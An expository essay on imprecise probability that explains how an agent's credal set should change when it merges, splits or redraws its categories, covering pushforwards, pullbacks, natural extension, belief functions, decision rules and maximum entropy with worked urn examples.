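# How sets of probabilities change when an agent redraws its categories

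## Sets of probabilities, state spaces and the maps between them

Imprecise probability is the study of beliefs that no single probability measure captures. An agent with such beliefs has a credal set, which is a set of probability measures over its state space, a list of mutually exclusive possibilities. There is a standard rule for changing the credal set in response to new evidence. The state space can also change, when the agent merges two possibilities it used to tell apart, splits one into several, or adopts a new description of the world. Statisticians, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed conflicting rules for these changes, and none is generally accepted.

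### Why an agent has to choose its states

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that only an agent bigger than its world could reason as the textbook Bayesian agent does, starting with a full description of every way the world might be and striking out those that its observations contradict. An agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot store even one exact description of it, so it has to use high-level models of things like tables and chairs. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, start from the similar idea that any reasoning attends to some details and ignores others, and that the state space records which. An agent that cares only whether an object is colourful needs two states, but it needs more if it cares which colour the object has.

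Decision theorists call such a restricted model a "small world", a term from Leonard Savage. Small worlds go out of date, and Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, models an agent who forecasts with one small-world model at a time, draws a rival at each step, and keeps whichever has the higher posterior probability. If the pool of models is finite and contains the correct one, and the search keeps returning to every model, her forecasts converge to the correct model's. She must remember all the past data, because she scores each new rival on it. Every model in the pool forecasts the same events, so the theorem doesn't cover how to translate beliefs when the events get new descriptions. Grant and Quiggin, in *Bounded Rationality and Small Worlds*, consider the related problem of when a small world is adequate for a given decision if the agent will later become aware of more.

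A change of description can also disrupt an agent's goals. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents whose goals refer to the states or objects of their current model. If an agent replaces that model, its goals may have no definite meaning in the new one. Demski and Garrabrant note, as a consolation, that what humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, so people can keep their values while physicists revise their account of what lies underneath.

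### Why a set of measures

Once it has its states, the agent could put one probability on each. Daniel Ellsberg gave a well-known argument against doing so. An urn holds 90 marbles, 30 of them red and the other 60 blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of drawing red, blue and yellow, the first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and hence *b* > *r*, so no single probability measure fits both preferences.

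A set of probability measures can represent the choices Ellsberg's subjects made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) fixes the probability of red at 1/3 and lets the probability of blue range from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is then 1/3 for a bet on red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Someone who dislikes unknown odds will therefore choose red over blue and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow", as Ellsberg's subjects did. How strongly this pattern supports using sets of probabilities is disputed. Some experiments find it less common than its fame suggests, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it as a habit of suspecting that whoever offers a bet has rigged it, which a model with single probabilities can accommodate.

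Other reasons for using sets concern evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and another has never been tossed. A single measure gives heads 1/2 in both cases, whereas a credal set can give exactly 1/2 for the first coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single measures reply that the difference shows up in how far one more toss would move the agent's belief. That is true, but it does not explain why someone might prefer to bet on the well-tested coin. Sets also let an agent suspend judgement by declining both sides of a bet. Under a single measure, at least one side of every bet has a non-negative expected value, so the agent should always find at least one side acceptable.

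### Credal sets, gambles and expectations

An urn holds 100 objects. The agent knows that 30 are colourless and the rest are red or blue, with between 20 and 40 red. It will draw one object at random, and its state space is {red, blue, colourless}. Every measure in its credal set assigns 0.3 to colourless, *p* to red and 0.7 − *p* to blue, where *p* is between 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of blue is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5.

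A credal set is usually closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that it includes every weighted average of its members. This agent's credal set is a line segment whose ends assign (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to red, blue and colourless. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the usual way to read such a set, which is that whatever holds for every measure in it holds for the agent. So this agent believes that blue has a probability of at least 0.3. It is indeterminate whether the agent thinks red is more likely than blue, because red is more likely when its probability *p* exceeds 0.35 and blue is more likely when *p* is below 0.35.

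A gamble is a function that gives a pay-off, in units of utility, for each state. Each measure in the set yields an expected value for the gamble. The smallest of these is its lower expectation and the largest its upper expectation. Because an expected value changes in a straight line as *p* moves, both extremes occur at the ends of the segment, and the lower expectation of any gamble *f* is the smaller of

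0.2 *f*(red) + 0.5 *f*(blue) + 0.3 *f*(colourless)

and

0.4 *f*(red) + 0.3 *f*(blue) + 0.3 *f*(colourless).

The upper expectation is the larger of the two. A ticket that pays 1 on red has a lower expectation of 0.2 and an upper expectation of 0.4, and a ticket that pays 1 on blue has 0.3 and 0.5. An agent that holds both tickets receives 1 if the object has any colour. The pair has an expectation of exactly 0.7 under every measure, although the two lower expectations add up to only 0.5. Blue is most probable when red is least probable, so an agent that valued each ticket at its own worst case and added the results would undervalue the pair.

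The lower expectation can be read as the most that the agent would pay for the gamble, and the upper expectation as the least for which it would sell. Bruno de Finetti's classical theory required the two prices to coincide, but Peter Walley, building on C. A. B. Smith, allowed them to differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* sets out a theorem that an agent's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of measures. Several sets can yield the same prices, but only one closed convex set does.

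The standard way to update on evidence is to condition each measure separately. Each measure's new probability for an event *A*, after the agent learns *E*, is its old probability for *A* and *E* together divided by its old probability for *E*. The agent discards measures that gave *E* probability zero. Suppose a friend truthfully reports that the object is not blue. The probability of red becomes *p*/(*p* + 0.3), which runs from 0.4 to about 0.57. The probability of colourless, which was exactly 0.3, now runs from about 0.43 to 0.6. Learning that the object is not blue has made the agent's belief about colourless less precise, because the size of the correction depends on *p*.

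### Coarsening, refinement and cells

Now let the agent stop caring which colour the object has. It sends red and blue to a single new state, colourful, and leaves colourless alone. A many-to-one map of this kind from an old state space onto a new one is a coarsening. The fine states that it sends to one coarse state form a cell, so here the cells are {red, blue} and {colourless}. The reverse change, which splits each coarse state into the members of its cell, is a refinement. (A cell may have just one member, as {colourless} does.)

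Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, describes the choice of states as a product of what the agent knows at a given time, which the agent may later want to refine. He shows that the agent can express in the fine space anything it can express in the coarse one, but often has to approximate in the other direction. "Colourful" becomes "red or blue" in the fine space, and nothing is lost. The friend's report, "not blue", covers red and colourless, and no event in the coarse space matches it. One approximation, the inner reduction, keeps only the coarse states whose whole cell fits the report. This leaves only colourless, which wrongly excludes red. The outer reduction keeps every coarse state whose cell overlaps with the report. This leaves both states, so the agent learns nothing from the report.

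An agent might replace {colourful, colourless} with {blue, not blue}. This change is neither a merge nor a split, because neither space is a coarsening of the other. *Visions of a generalized probability theory* (2018) covers such cases with compatible frames, where a "frame" is a state space. Two frames are compatible if some finer frame can express the propositions of both. The three-colour space does that here, so the agent can move from one space to the other by splitting and then merging.

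So far this covers only states and events, and an agent needs a further rule to carry its beliefs from one space to another. The obvious candidate for a merge is the pushforward, which adds up each measure's probabilities within cells and here gives colourful a probability of exactly 0.7. One candidate for a split is the pullback, the credal set of all measures on the fine space that agree with the given beliefs about cells. It is disputed whether an agent should follow either rule.

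### Three rules for choosing

An agent with a single measure picks the option with the highest expected value. When the agent has a set of measures, that option may differ from one measure to another, so theorists have proposed several other decision rules, three of which matter most here.

Gamma-maximin picks the option with the highest lower expectation. Maximality rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expectation under every measure in the set. E-admissibility permits an option if it is best under at least one measure in the set.

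The agent can choose a ticket that pays 1 on red, a ticket that pays 1 on blue, or a sure payment of 0.32.

| Option | Lower and upper expectation | Gamma-maximin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on red | 0.2 to 0.4 | rejects | permits | permits |
| Ticket on blue | 0.3 to 0.5 | rejects | permits | permits |
| Sure 0.32 | 0.32 | picks | permits | rejects |

Gamma-maximin selects the sure 0.32 because the lowest expected values of the two tickets are only 0.2 and 0.3. Maximality rejects none of the three options, since for any two of them, each has the higher expected value under some measure. E-admissibility rejects only the sure amount. Red and blue have a combined probability of 0.7, so under every measure at least one ticket has an expected value of 0.35 or more, though which ticket it is depends on the measure.

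In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues use a two-state choice with the same structure. They trace the split to the use of pairwise comparisons in gamma-maximin and maximality, whereas E-admissibility depends on the whole menu. Part of the disagreement goes away if the agent may randomise. If it tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket to take, its expected payoff is half of 0.7, or 0.35, under every measure, so maximality now rejects the sure 0.32, as E-admissibility already did. Walley proved more generally that maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options if the menu contains every mixture of its options and the credal set is closed and convex.

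Schervish and colleagues prove that none of the three rules lets a bookmaker build a sure loss for the agent out of bets that the agent strictly prefers to no bet. The rules differ in what they permit when the agent knows little. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, observes that under maximality and E-admissibility a smaller credal set never permits more options, so better information narrows the choice. Gamma-maximin usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing.

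Each approach has awkward cases when choices come in sequence. Gamma-maximin can lead an agent to make plans that conflict with its own later choices. The permissive rules face a problem made famous by Adam Elga. Suppose an agent is offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. The permissive rules let the agent refuse both, since each has an expectation anywhere from −10 to 15, even though accepting both would guarantee a gain of 5. Elga took this as a reason to hold precise probabilities, but Bradley and Steele answer that a rule can reasonably permit both refusals.

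### Four tests for a change of categories

Any proposal for carrying a credal set from one state space to another faces four questions.

The probabilities a rule assigns can depend on the categories chosen. Halpern and Koller describe a reasoner who has no information about whether an object is colourful and who uses maximum entropy, which picks the most evenly spread measure that fits what is known. If "colourful" is the only proposition, its probability is 1/2. If "colourful" instead means "red or blue or green", with each of the three free to be true or false, seven of the eight combinations make the object colourful, so the probability is 7/8. A rule is independent of the categories if it gives the same answer to any question that can be expressed in both state spaces.

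An agent may be unable to learn from evidence if its credal set is vacuous, meaning that it contains every probability measure. Suppose there are two hypotheses and the evidence has a positive probability under each. As the prior for the first hypothesis ranges from 0 to 1, so does its posterior, so the interval stays the same however strongly the evidence favours one side. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted it as what one should expect from total ignorance, while Susanna Rinard concluded that a vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. An agent that splits a state and has no opinion about the parts has the same problem with respect to those parts.

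An agent may end up with a different credal set depending on whether it conditions on its evidence before or after merging states. After the merge, it cannot condition on the friend's report that the object is not blue, because the new state space has no event corresponding to that report. Dilation, in which a probability interval widens whatever the agent learns, is a further complication.

Merging categories can remove distinctions that an agent needs for its decisions. After the merge into colourful and colourless, the agent can still price any gamble that pays the same on red as on blue, such as a ticket on colourful, which is still worth 0.7. The separate tickets on red and blue are no longer gambles on its state space, because each pays two different amounts within the colourful cell. The agent loses nothing by merging if it will only ever meet gambles of the first kind, but if it may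 be offered the ticket on red, the ticket on blue and the sure 0.32, it can no longer represent that choice.

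## The view that a change of categories should add no beliefs

An agent that splits "colourful" into red and blue gains two words but no evidence. The most cautious view of how its credal set should then change is that the agent keeps every belief it can still express and forms no others. Any opinion about red versus blue must come from something else it learns or judges. Walley's theory of lower expectations has such a rule, called natural extension, and Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions has another, called vacuous extension. The two rules use different mathematics but give the same result wherever both apply.

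Much of the case for this view consists of objections to filling in the missing detail. An agent that gives colourful a probability of 0.7 and divides it equally between red and blue gives red 0.35. If it had divided colourful equally among red, navy and sky blue, it would have given red about 0.23. The probability of red therefore depends on how many names the agent has for blue. An agent that adds no beliefs avoids this dependence on categories, which also affects maximum entropy.

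### Merging states

Let *f* be a coarsening, which maps each fine state *x* to a coarse state *f*(*x*). Both spaces are finite, and every coarse state has at least one fine state mapped to it. Let *g* be a gamble on the coarse space and *h* a gamble on the fine space.

The pushforward of a measure *P* gives each coarse event the probability that *P* gives to the fine states that *f* maps into it. For a credal set *M*, push(*M*) is the set of pushforwards of its members. In the three-colour example, *M* is a line segment of measures, but push(*M*) contains only one measure because every member of *M* gives "colourful" probability 0.7.

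Merging does not change the price of any gamble that the agent can still express. A coarse gamble *g* corresponds to a fine gamble that pays *g*(*f*(*x*)) in state *x*, and so pays the same amount throughout each cell. Mathematicians write this fine gamble as *g*∘*f*. For any measure *P*,

sum over *y* of *g*(*y*) × *P*(cell of *y*) = sum over *x* of *g*(*f*(*x*)) × *P*(*x*),

because the right-hand side just writes out each cell's probability state by state. The left-hand side is the expectation of *g* under the pushforward of *P*, and the right-hand side is the expectation of *g*∘*f* under *P* itself. Taking the smallest value over *M* on both sides shows that the coarse lower expectation of *g* equals the fine lower expectation of *g*∘*f*. The same goes for upper expectations.

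So the agent has not become surer of anything, even though the coarse credal set is precise. The agent was imprecise only about how the 0.7 divides between red and blue, and after the merge no gamble on its state space depends on that split.

It also makes no difference whether the agent merges categories in one step or several. *Statistical models as natural transformations* (2026) expresses this by calling the pushforward a functor, a construction that preserves the chaining of maps. An agent that adds up the probabilities of shades to get those of colours, and then adds those up to get the probability of "colourful", gets the same total as one that adds up the probabilities of the shades directly.

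### Splitting states

When an agent splits its categories, it starts with a credal set *N* on the coarse space. The pullback, pull(*N*), contains every measure on the fine space whose pushforward belongs to *N*. The lower expectation of a fine gamble *h* over pull(*N*) equals the lower expectation over *N* of the coarse gamble that pays, in each cell, the smallest amount *h* pays there.

The lowest expected value of *h* over the pullback equals the lowest expected value, over *N*, of the coarse gamble that pays *h*'s minimum in each cell. No measure in the pullback can give *h* a smaller expected value, because *h* pays at least its cell minimum in every state. To construct a measure that gives *h* exactly this value, we start with a measure in *N* that is worst for the coarse gamble and put the whole probability of each cell on a state in that cell where *h* pays least. The resulting measure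 is in the pullback because membership depends only on the totals for cells. For the upper expectation, each cell's maximum replaces its minimum.

An agent gives colourful a probability of exactly 0.7 and then splits that category into red and blue. Within the colourful cell, a ticket that pays 1 on red has a minimum payoff of 0 and a maximum of 1, so its lower expectation is 0 and its upper expectation is 0.7. A gamble that pays 10 on red, 4 on blue and 1 on colourless has a lower expectation of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 and an upper expectation of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3.

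Walley arrived at this rule from a more general problem, in which an agent has settled the most it would pay for some gambles and someone then offers it a new one. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, illustrates the problem with Jack, a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn. Jack would pay up to 4,000 euros for a prize worth nothing on green, 5,000 on red and 9,000 on black. The host now offers him a prize worth 2,000 on green, 3,000 on red and 4,000 on black.

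If Jack bought a one-fifth share of the old prize at his own price, he would lose 800 on green, gain 200 on red and gain 1,000 on black. If he bought the new prize for 2,800, he would lose 800 on green, gain 200 on red and gain 1,200 on black, which is at least as good whatever he draws. He should therefore be willing to pay 2,800 for it. Natural extension sets the price of every new gamble in this way, at the highest level that the agent's existing prices already commit it to. (Jack has also priced one other prize, but that does not raise the figure.)

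Miranda shows that the natural extension of a gamble is also its smallest expected value over the measures compatible with the prices the agent started with. An agent that splits its states starts with prices for the gambles that pay the same throughout each cell. The measures compatible with those prices are exactly the members of the pullback, so the pullback is natural extension applied to a split. If the agent's coarse beliefs are precise, the lower probability of a fine event is the probability of the largest union of cells inside it. The event "red" contains no whole cell, so it has lower probability 0, while "red or colourless" contains the colourless cell and has lower probability 0.3.

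Natural extension sets the lowest buying prices of any coherent extension of the agent's prices. Any other coherent extension makes the agent pay more for at least one gamble, which requires a judgement that its earlier prices do not imply. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) therefore calls natural extension the most conservative extension, and notes that it is transitive. Transitivity means that an agent that splits its states in stages ends up with the same beliefs as one that splits them all at once.

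### Round trips

Splitting and then merging returns the original credal set, that is, push(pull(*N*)) = *N*. By definition, every measure in the pullback has its pushforward in *N*, so the result contains no measures outside *N*. It also contains all of *N*, because every measure in *N* is the pushforward of some fine measure, for instance one that puts the probability of each coarse state on a single member of its cell.

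Merging categories and then splitting them again gives a set, pull(push(*M*)), that contains the original set *M*. A fine measure belongs to this set if its pushforward is in push(*M*), and every measure in *M* meets that condition. So does every other fine measure with the same cell totals as some measure in *M*. The two sets are equal only if *M* already contained all of these measures, meaning that the agent had no opinion about how probability is divided within any cell.

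The agent in the three-colour example did have such an opinion, and the round trip costs it that opinion:

| | Original beliefs | After merging | After splitting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red | 0.2 to 0.4 | cannot express | 0 to 0.7 |
| Blue | 0.3 to 0.5 | cannot express | 0 to 0.7 |
| Gamble paying 10 on red, 4 on blue, 1 on colourless | 4.3 to 5.5 | cannot express | 3.1 to 7.3 |

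An agent can lose much more than this when neither state space is a coarsening of the other. Suppose it gives colourful a probability of exactly 0.7 and switches from {colourful, colourless} to {blue, not blue}. It first splits colourful into red and blue, where blue can have any probability from 0 to 0.7, and then merges red with colourless. When it switches back, the probability of colourful can be anything from 0 to 1, because "not blue" may have probability 1, and all of that may belong to red or all of it to colourless. The agent added no beliefs in either switch, but it has lost everything it knew. It would have lost nothing if it had kept its credal set on {red, blue, colourless} and used the other two spaces only to ask questions.

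Kohlas, Casanova and Zaffalon (2021), in *Information algebras of coherent sets of gambles in general possibility spaces*, study round trips of this kind, which they call extraction. They treat a division of the fine states into cells as a question, with the cells as its possible answers. To extract what an agent believes about a question, they keep only the acceptable gambles that pay the same throughout each cell, then add whatever follows by natural extension. For credal sets, this amounts to merging and then splitting. They prove that extraction never adds information, and that extracting for a fine question and then for a coarser one gives the same result as extracting for the coarser one directly.

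If neither question refines the other, the order of extraction can matter. Kohlas and colleagues show that it does not matter when the two partitions commute. Two partitions commute if any state that can be reached by a step within a cell of one and then a step within a cell of the other can also be reached by taking the steps in the opposite order. Partitions by separate variables, such as colour and size, commute if every combination of values is possible. The partitions {colourful, colourless} and {blue, not blue} do not commute. A step within "colourful" can lead from blue to red, and a step within "not blue" can then lead from red to colourless. In the opposite order, the first step has to stay at blue, and the second can reach red but not colourless.

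### Set-valued maps and belief functions

A split sends each coarse state to a set of fine ones. Statisticians had studied such maps before Walley did. Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, started with an ordinary probability measure on one space and a map from each point in that space to a set of points in a second space. The lower probability of an event in the second space is the total probability of the points whose image lies entirely inside the event. The upper probability is the total for the points whose image overlaps it.

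If the map sends colourful to {red, blue} and colourless to {colourless}, Dempster's bounds are the same as those of the pullback. But the sets he maps to may also overlap, whereas the cells of a partition cannot. Suppose a camera reads "bright" with probability 0.6 and "dull" with probability 0.4. A bright reading is compatible with red or blue, and a dull reading is compatible with blue or colourless. The probability of red then lies between 0 and 0.6, and the probability of blue lies between 0 and 1. The probability of "red or blue" is at least 0.6, because a bright reading guarantees it.

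The construction requires every point to have at least one possible image, as *On using random relations to generate upper and lower probabilities* points out for a version that uses relations instead of maps. An empty image lies inside every event and overlaps none, so it would add to an event's lower probability but not its upper one, and the lower could exceed the upper. Petturiti and Vantaggi, in *Upper and lower conditional probabilities induced by a multivalued mapping*, extend Dempster's bounds to conditional probabilities.

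Shafer built his theory of belief functions on Dempster's work. In *Reasoning with random sets*, Cuzzolin (2024) defines a belief function by masses, which are non-negative numbers assigned to sets of states and summing to 1. The belief in an event is the total mass of the sets inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. Masses cannot describe every credal set, but they can describe the one in the three-colour example, with 0.2 on {red}, 0.3 on {blue}, 0.3 on {colourless} and 0.2 on {red, blue}. Red then has a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, the same bounds as before. The mass on {red, blue} represents the 20 objects in the urn that the agent knows to be coloured but cannot assign to either colour.

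A refining, in Shafer's sense, maps each coarse state to a non-empty set of fine states, called its cell. The cells do not overlap, and together they cover the fine space. Vacuous extension moves the mass of each coarse set to the union of the corresponding cells. To go from fine to coarse, the agent moves the mass of each fine set to its outer reduction, the set of coarse states whose cells overlap it. Merging red and blue combines the masses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 into 0.7 on {colourful}. Splitting them again moves all 0.7 to {red, blue}, because the merge erased the separate masses on red alone and blue alone. The belief in red falls to 0 and its plausibility rises to 0.7.

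These operations agree with the pushforward and the pullback in general. The lower expectation of a gamble under a belief function is the sum, over all sets with mass, of the mass times the smallest amount the gamble pays in the set. Moving a mass from a coarse set to its cells therefore has the same effect on lower expectations as replacing the gamble by its minimum in each cell. Cuzzolin also gives the version for variables. If an agent with beliefs about the weather starts to consider the colour of a car, it moves its mass on "rain" to "rain, with a car of any colour", and so forms no belief about which colours go with rain.

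### Combining beliefs and merging states

Suppose the agent consults two advisers. Ruth gives red probability 0.7 and colourless 0.3, while Ben gives blue 0.7 and colourless 0.3. If the agent trusts both completely, it should keep only the measures that both allow, which are those in the intersection of their credal sets. Each adviser allows a single measure and the two differ, so the intersection is empty and the agent learns that at least one adviser is wrong. If the agent merges red and blue into "colourful" before comparing the advisers, both give colourful 0.7 and colourless 0.3, so they agree.

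Merging first can lose information even when the advisers do not contradict each other. Suppose Ruth now says only that red has a probability of at least 0.4, and Ben says only that blue has at least 0.3. Together these imply that colourful has at least 0.7. If the agent merges first, Ruth's claim implies only that colourful has at least 0.4, and Ben's only that it has at least 0.3, so the combination supports only 0.4. In general, intersecting the sets and then merging gives a subset of what merging first would give, and it may be strictly smaller.

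The gap can be larger under Dempster's rule, the standard way of combining independent belief functions. The rule multiplies the masses of each pair of sets, gives the product to their intersection, discards the products for pairs that do not overlap, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. With Ruth's and Ben's original beliefs, the only overlapping pair in the three-colour space is colourless with colourless, with a product of 0.09. After rescaling, the agent is certain that the object is colourless, although both advisers thought it probably was not. If the agent merges first, the products are 0.49 for colourful and 0.09 for colourless, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16.

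The fine calculation reaches certainty by discarding 91% of the product mass, so its extra detail is not enough reason to think it is right. An agent that saw this much conflict would do better to question its advisers. The coarse calculation does not show the conflict, so it gives the agent no reason to question them. Cuzzolin reports that the choice of a combination rule remains unsettled because it seems to depend on how reliable and independent the sources are, which the agent rarely knows.

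Kohlas and colleagues prove when the order of combining and extracting makes no difference. A contradiction remains a contradiction after extraction, so an agent that combines first will still notice the conflict when it turns to the coarse question. It may extract first without loss if one of the two bodies of belief already concerns only the coarse question, as when Ben has views on "colourful" but none on red or blue. It may also do so if, given an answer to the coarse question, its advisers' topics place no restriction on each other. For example, if Ruth knows about shades and Ben about how colour goes with size, and any shade of a colour can occur in any size, the agent can reduce both reports to colour before it combines them. If the agent wants only what both advisers accept, rather than everything that either accepts, the order never matters.

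These results favour combining beliefs in a space fine enough to express every distinction the sources make. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dempster–Shafer theory* describes a convention with this effect: people extend belief functions from different spaces vacuously to a common space before combining them. The convention cannot recover a conflict that was lost when one of the sources merged categories before reporting.

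### Cells without opinions

The main objection to the cautious view is that it leaves the agent with no opinion about what happens inside a cell. After a split, the share of colourful objects that are red can be anything from 0 to 1. The agent treats "all the colourful objects are red" as no less credible than "about half of them are".

De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, accept that adding no beliefs can leave an agent with a completely uninformative probability. In their example, a medical test never errs, 99% of patients are healthy, and 1% are ill. One patient's result is missing. The probability that this patient is healthy is 0.99 only if results go missing equally often for both groups, so the doctor has to split each state according to whether the result arrives. If she knows nothing about why results go missing, she must allow that the laboratory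 might lose only positive results, in which case the patient is certainly ill, or only negative ones, in which case the patient is certainly healthy. Her probability that the patient is healthy therefore ranges from 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon regard this as the correct answer, and think that a doctor who wants a narrower range should find out more about the laboratory.

They add that further information of this kind can refine the doctor's conclusions but never contradict them. The same is true of any split. When an agent learns something about the proportions within its cells, it removes measures from the pullback. Its buying prices can then only rise and its selling prices can only fall, so it never has to withdraw an offer. By contrast, an agent that shared the 0.7 equally between red and blue would have to withdraw its price of 0.35 for a ticket on red if it learned that at most 30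 of the 100 objects were red.

This defence works for information that restricts the proportions directly, such as a partial count of the urn, but not for ordinary fallible evidence, such as a report of "red" from a witness who names colours correctly nine times out of ten. The agent's opinion about red within the colourful cell is vacuous, so belief inertia prevents the report from narrowing it.

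The objection is stronger for large cells. A hundred tosses of a coin have 2^100 possible sequences but only 101 possible numbers of heads. Suppose an agent has tracked only the number of heads, knows that it was 50, and now starts to distinguish the sequences. Most people would say the probability that the first toss was heads is 1/2, but the pullback allows any probability from 0 to 1, because the cell contains some sequences that start with heads and others that start with tails.

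Walley's theory allows a reply to the charge that the agent must remain ignorant for ever. Miranda notes that Walley thought coherence might be too weak to capture all the requirements of rationality, and that an agent may add further ones such as symmetry. If the agent judges that the order of the tosses makes no difference and adds this to its beliefs, natural extension gives heads on the first toss a probability of exactly 1/2. If it judges red and blue to be equally likely, it gets 0.35 for each. The cautious view forbids only deriving these numbers from the split itself. But the agent must still find its own grounds for each judgement of symmetry. People who redraw their categories usually have reasons for where they draw the lines, and the pullback doesn't use those reasons.

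## The view that the choice of categories is itself information

An agent that splits "colourful" into red and blue, rather than into red, navy and sky blue, usually has a reason. Its instruments may distinguish red from blue but not navy from sky blue, or it may expect red and blue to turn up about equally often. Some theorists conclude that a list of categories already reflects the agent's beliefs, and that the agent may use those beliefs to assign definite probabilities to its new states. But two agents with the same evidence can then disagree merely because they use different words.

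### Equal weights and maximum entropy

The simplest way to fill a cell is the principle of indifference, which goes back to Laplace. An agent with no reason to favour one state over another gives them equal probabilities. Maximum entropy extends this idea to agents that know something. The entropy of a measure *P* is

−(sum over *x* of *P*(*x*) × log *P*(*x*)),

which is largest when all the probabilities are equal. The agent considers every measure that fits what it knows and picks the one with the highest entropy.

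When an agent splits its states, the entropy of a fine measure divides into two parts:

entropy of the cell totals + sum over cells of *P*(cell) × entropy within the cell.

If an agent's coarse beliefs fix the total probability of each cell, the agent can raise the entropy only by spreading that probability more evenly within the cell. So if colourful has probability 0.7 and is split into red and blue, each gets 0.35. If the agent also knows that at most 30 of the 100 objects are red, the most even split it can make is 0.3 for red and 0.4 for blue.

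For the agent that recorded only the total of 50 heads in 100 tosses, maximum entropy assigns a probability of 1/2 to heads on the first toss, which the pullback left undetermined.

*Measure Selection* (Jaeger, 2013) also explains a formal defence of the rule. If the agent's set of measures records everything it knows, and it must still choose one of them, it should add as little as possible to what it knows. Shore and Johnson, and later Paris and Vencovská, turned this requirement into precise conditions. One is that if the agent knows some facts about colour, others about size and nothing about how the two relate, it should treat them as independent. Another is that the facts about size should not affect its conclusions about colour. A third is that the agent should keep its chosen measure when it learns something that the measure already satisfies. Under mild further assumptions, maximum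 entropy is the only rule that meets all their conditions.

Jaeger doubts that adding as little information as possible is always the right aim. Suppose someone tells the agent that a biased coin has a probability of heads between 0.6 and 0.9. Maximum entropy gives 0.6, the permitted value closest to 1/2. But the range probably came from someone who tossed the coin, saw heads about 75% of the time and added a margin of error, so 0.75 is a better guess. In another example, one of two parties in an election has won at least 5% of the vote and the other at least 55%. Maximum entropy gives the smaller party 45%. But if the figures come from a partial count with 60% of the votes in, the smaller party's final share will be nearer 8%.

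A rival rule, centre of mass, averages all the permitted measures, which gives 0.75 for the coin and 25% for the smaller party. It amounts to ordinary Bayesian conditioning from an even prior over measures. Its dependence on vocabulary is especially awkward, because the probability of heads changes if the agent adds a word for whether the coin is a quarter, even if the agent knows nothing about whether it is. Maximum entropy avoids this fault, but its results also depend on vocabulary.

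### One set of facts in two vocabularies

Maximum entropy gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2 if it is the agent's only proposition, and 7/8 if it means "red or blue or green". In Halpern and Koller's other example, the two vocabularies have the same number of words. An agent learns that half of all birds fly. If its words are "bird" and "fly", there are four combinations, and flying and flightless birds must be equally probable. Maximum entropy gives each combination 1/4, which meets this condition, so the probability of a bird is 1/2. If its words are "bird" and "flying bird", there are only three combinations, since a flying bird must be a bird. Maximum entropy gives each of these 1/3, which also meets the condition, so the probability of a bird is 2/3.

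Some defenders of maximum entropy accept this result. Jaeger imagines an agent that gives "there is life on Mars" a probability of 1/2 and "there is plant life or animal life on Mars" a probability of 3/4. He reports that Paris and Vencovská regard the choice between the two expressions as information that may well affect what one should infer.

*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) discusses a similar reply to a puzzle from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If an agent gives equal weight to sides of 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 metres, the probability that the next box has a side of at most 1 metre is 1/2. If the agent gives equal weight to face areas of 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 square metres, the probability of the same event is 1/4. Jon Williamson replies that the agent's evidence determines which variable is basic, so an agent who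 learned about the factory in terms of side length should spread its probability evenly over lengths. But an inspector who read a brochure listing lengths and a colleague who read one listing areas would then price the same bet differently, even if both could convert one to the other.

The choice of states can even determine whether an agent learns. Suppose an agent will see 100 tosses of a coin of unknown bias. If it gives all 2^100 sequences equal probabilities, it treats the tosses as independent, as Rudolf Carnap noted. After seeing 90 heads in the first 99 tosses, it still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the last. If it instead gives equal probabilities to the 101 possible numbers of heads, and divides the probability of each number evenly among the sequences with that many heads, it gives heads a probability of 91/101 (about 0.90) on the last toss. An agent that thinks the coin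 has a fixed bias has good reason to prefer the second method. But that reason comes from what it knows about coins, which it could state directly instead of leaving implicit in a list of states.

Halpern and Koller have some sympathy for the view that a vocabulary carries information. A vocabulary can encode its designer's bias about the world, and machine learning researchers have long accepted that learning from evidence requires some bias. As a counterexample, they describe two agents that have different sensors, and hence different vocabularies, and have not yet observed anything. Both can talk about the distance to a certain tree. It would be odd if they disagreed about that distance, and odder still if each changed its mind when they swapped sensors.

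### What a category-independent rule can conclude

Halpern and Koller asked whether any rule could avoid this dependence. They define an inference procedure as a rule that selects some or all of the measures that satisfy the agent's premises. The agent then concludes whatever holds for every selected measure. Maximum entropy selects the measures with the highest entropy. Entailment selects the whole set, so the agent concludes only what follows from the premises. After a split, an agent that uses entailment has the pullback as its credal set.

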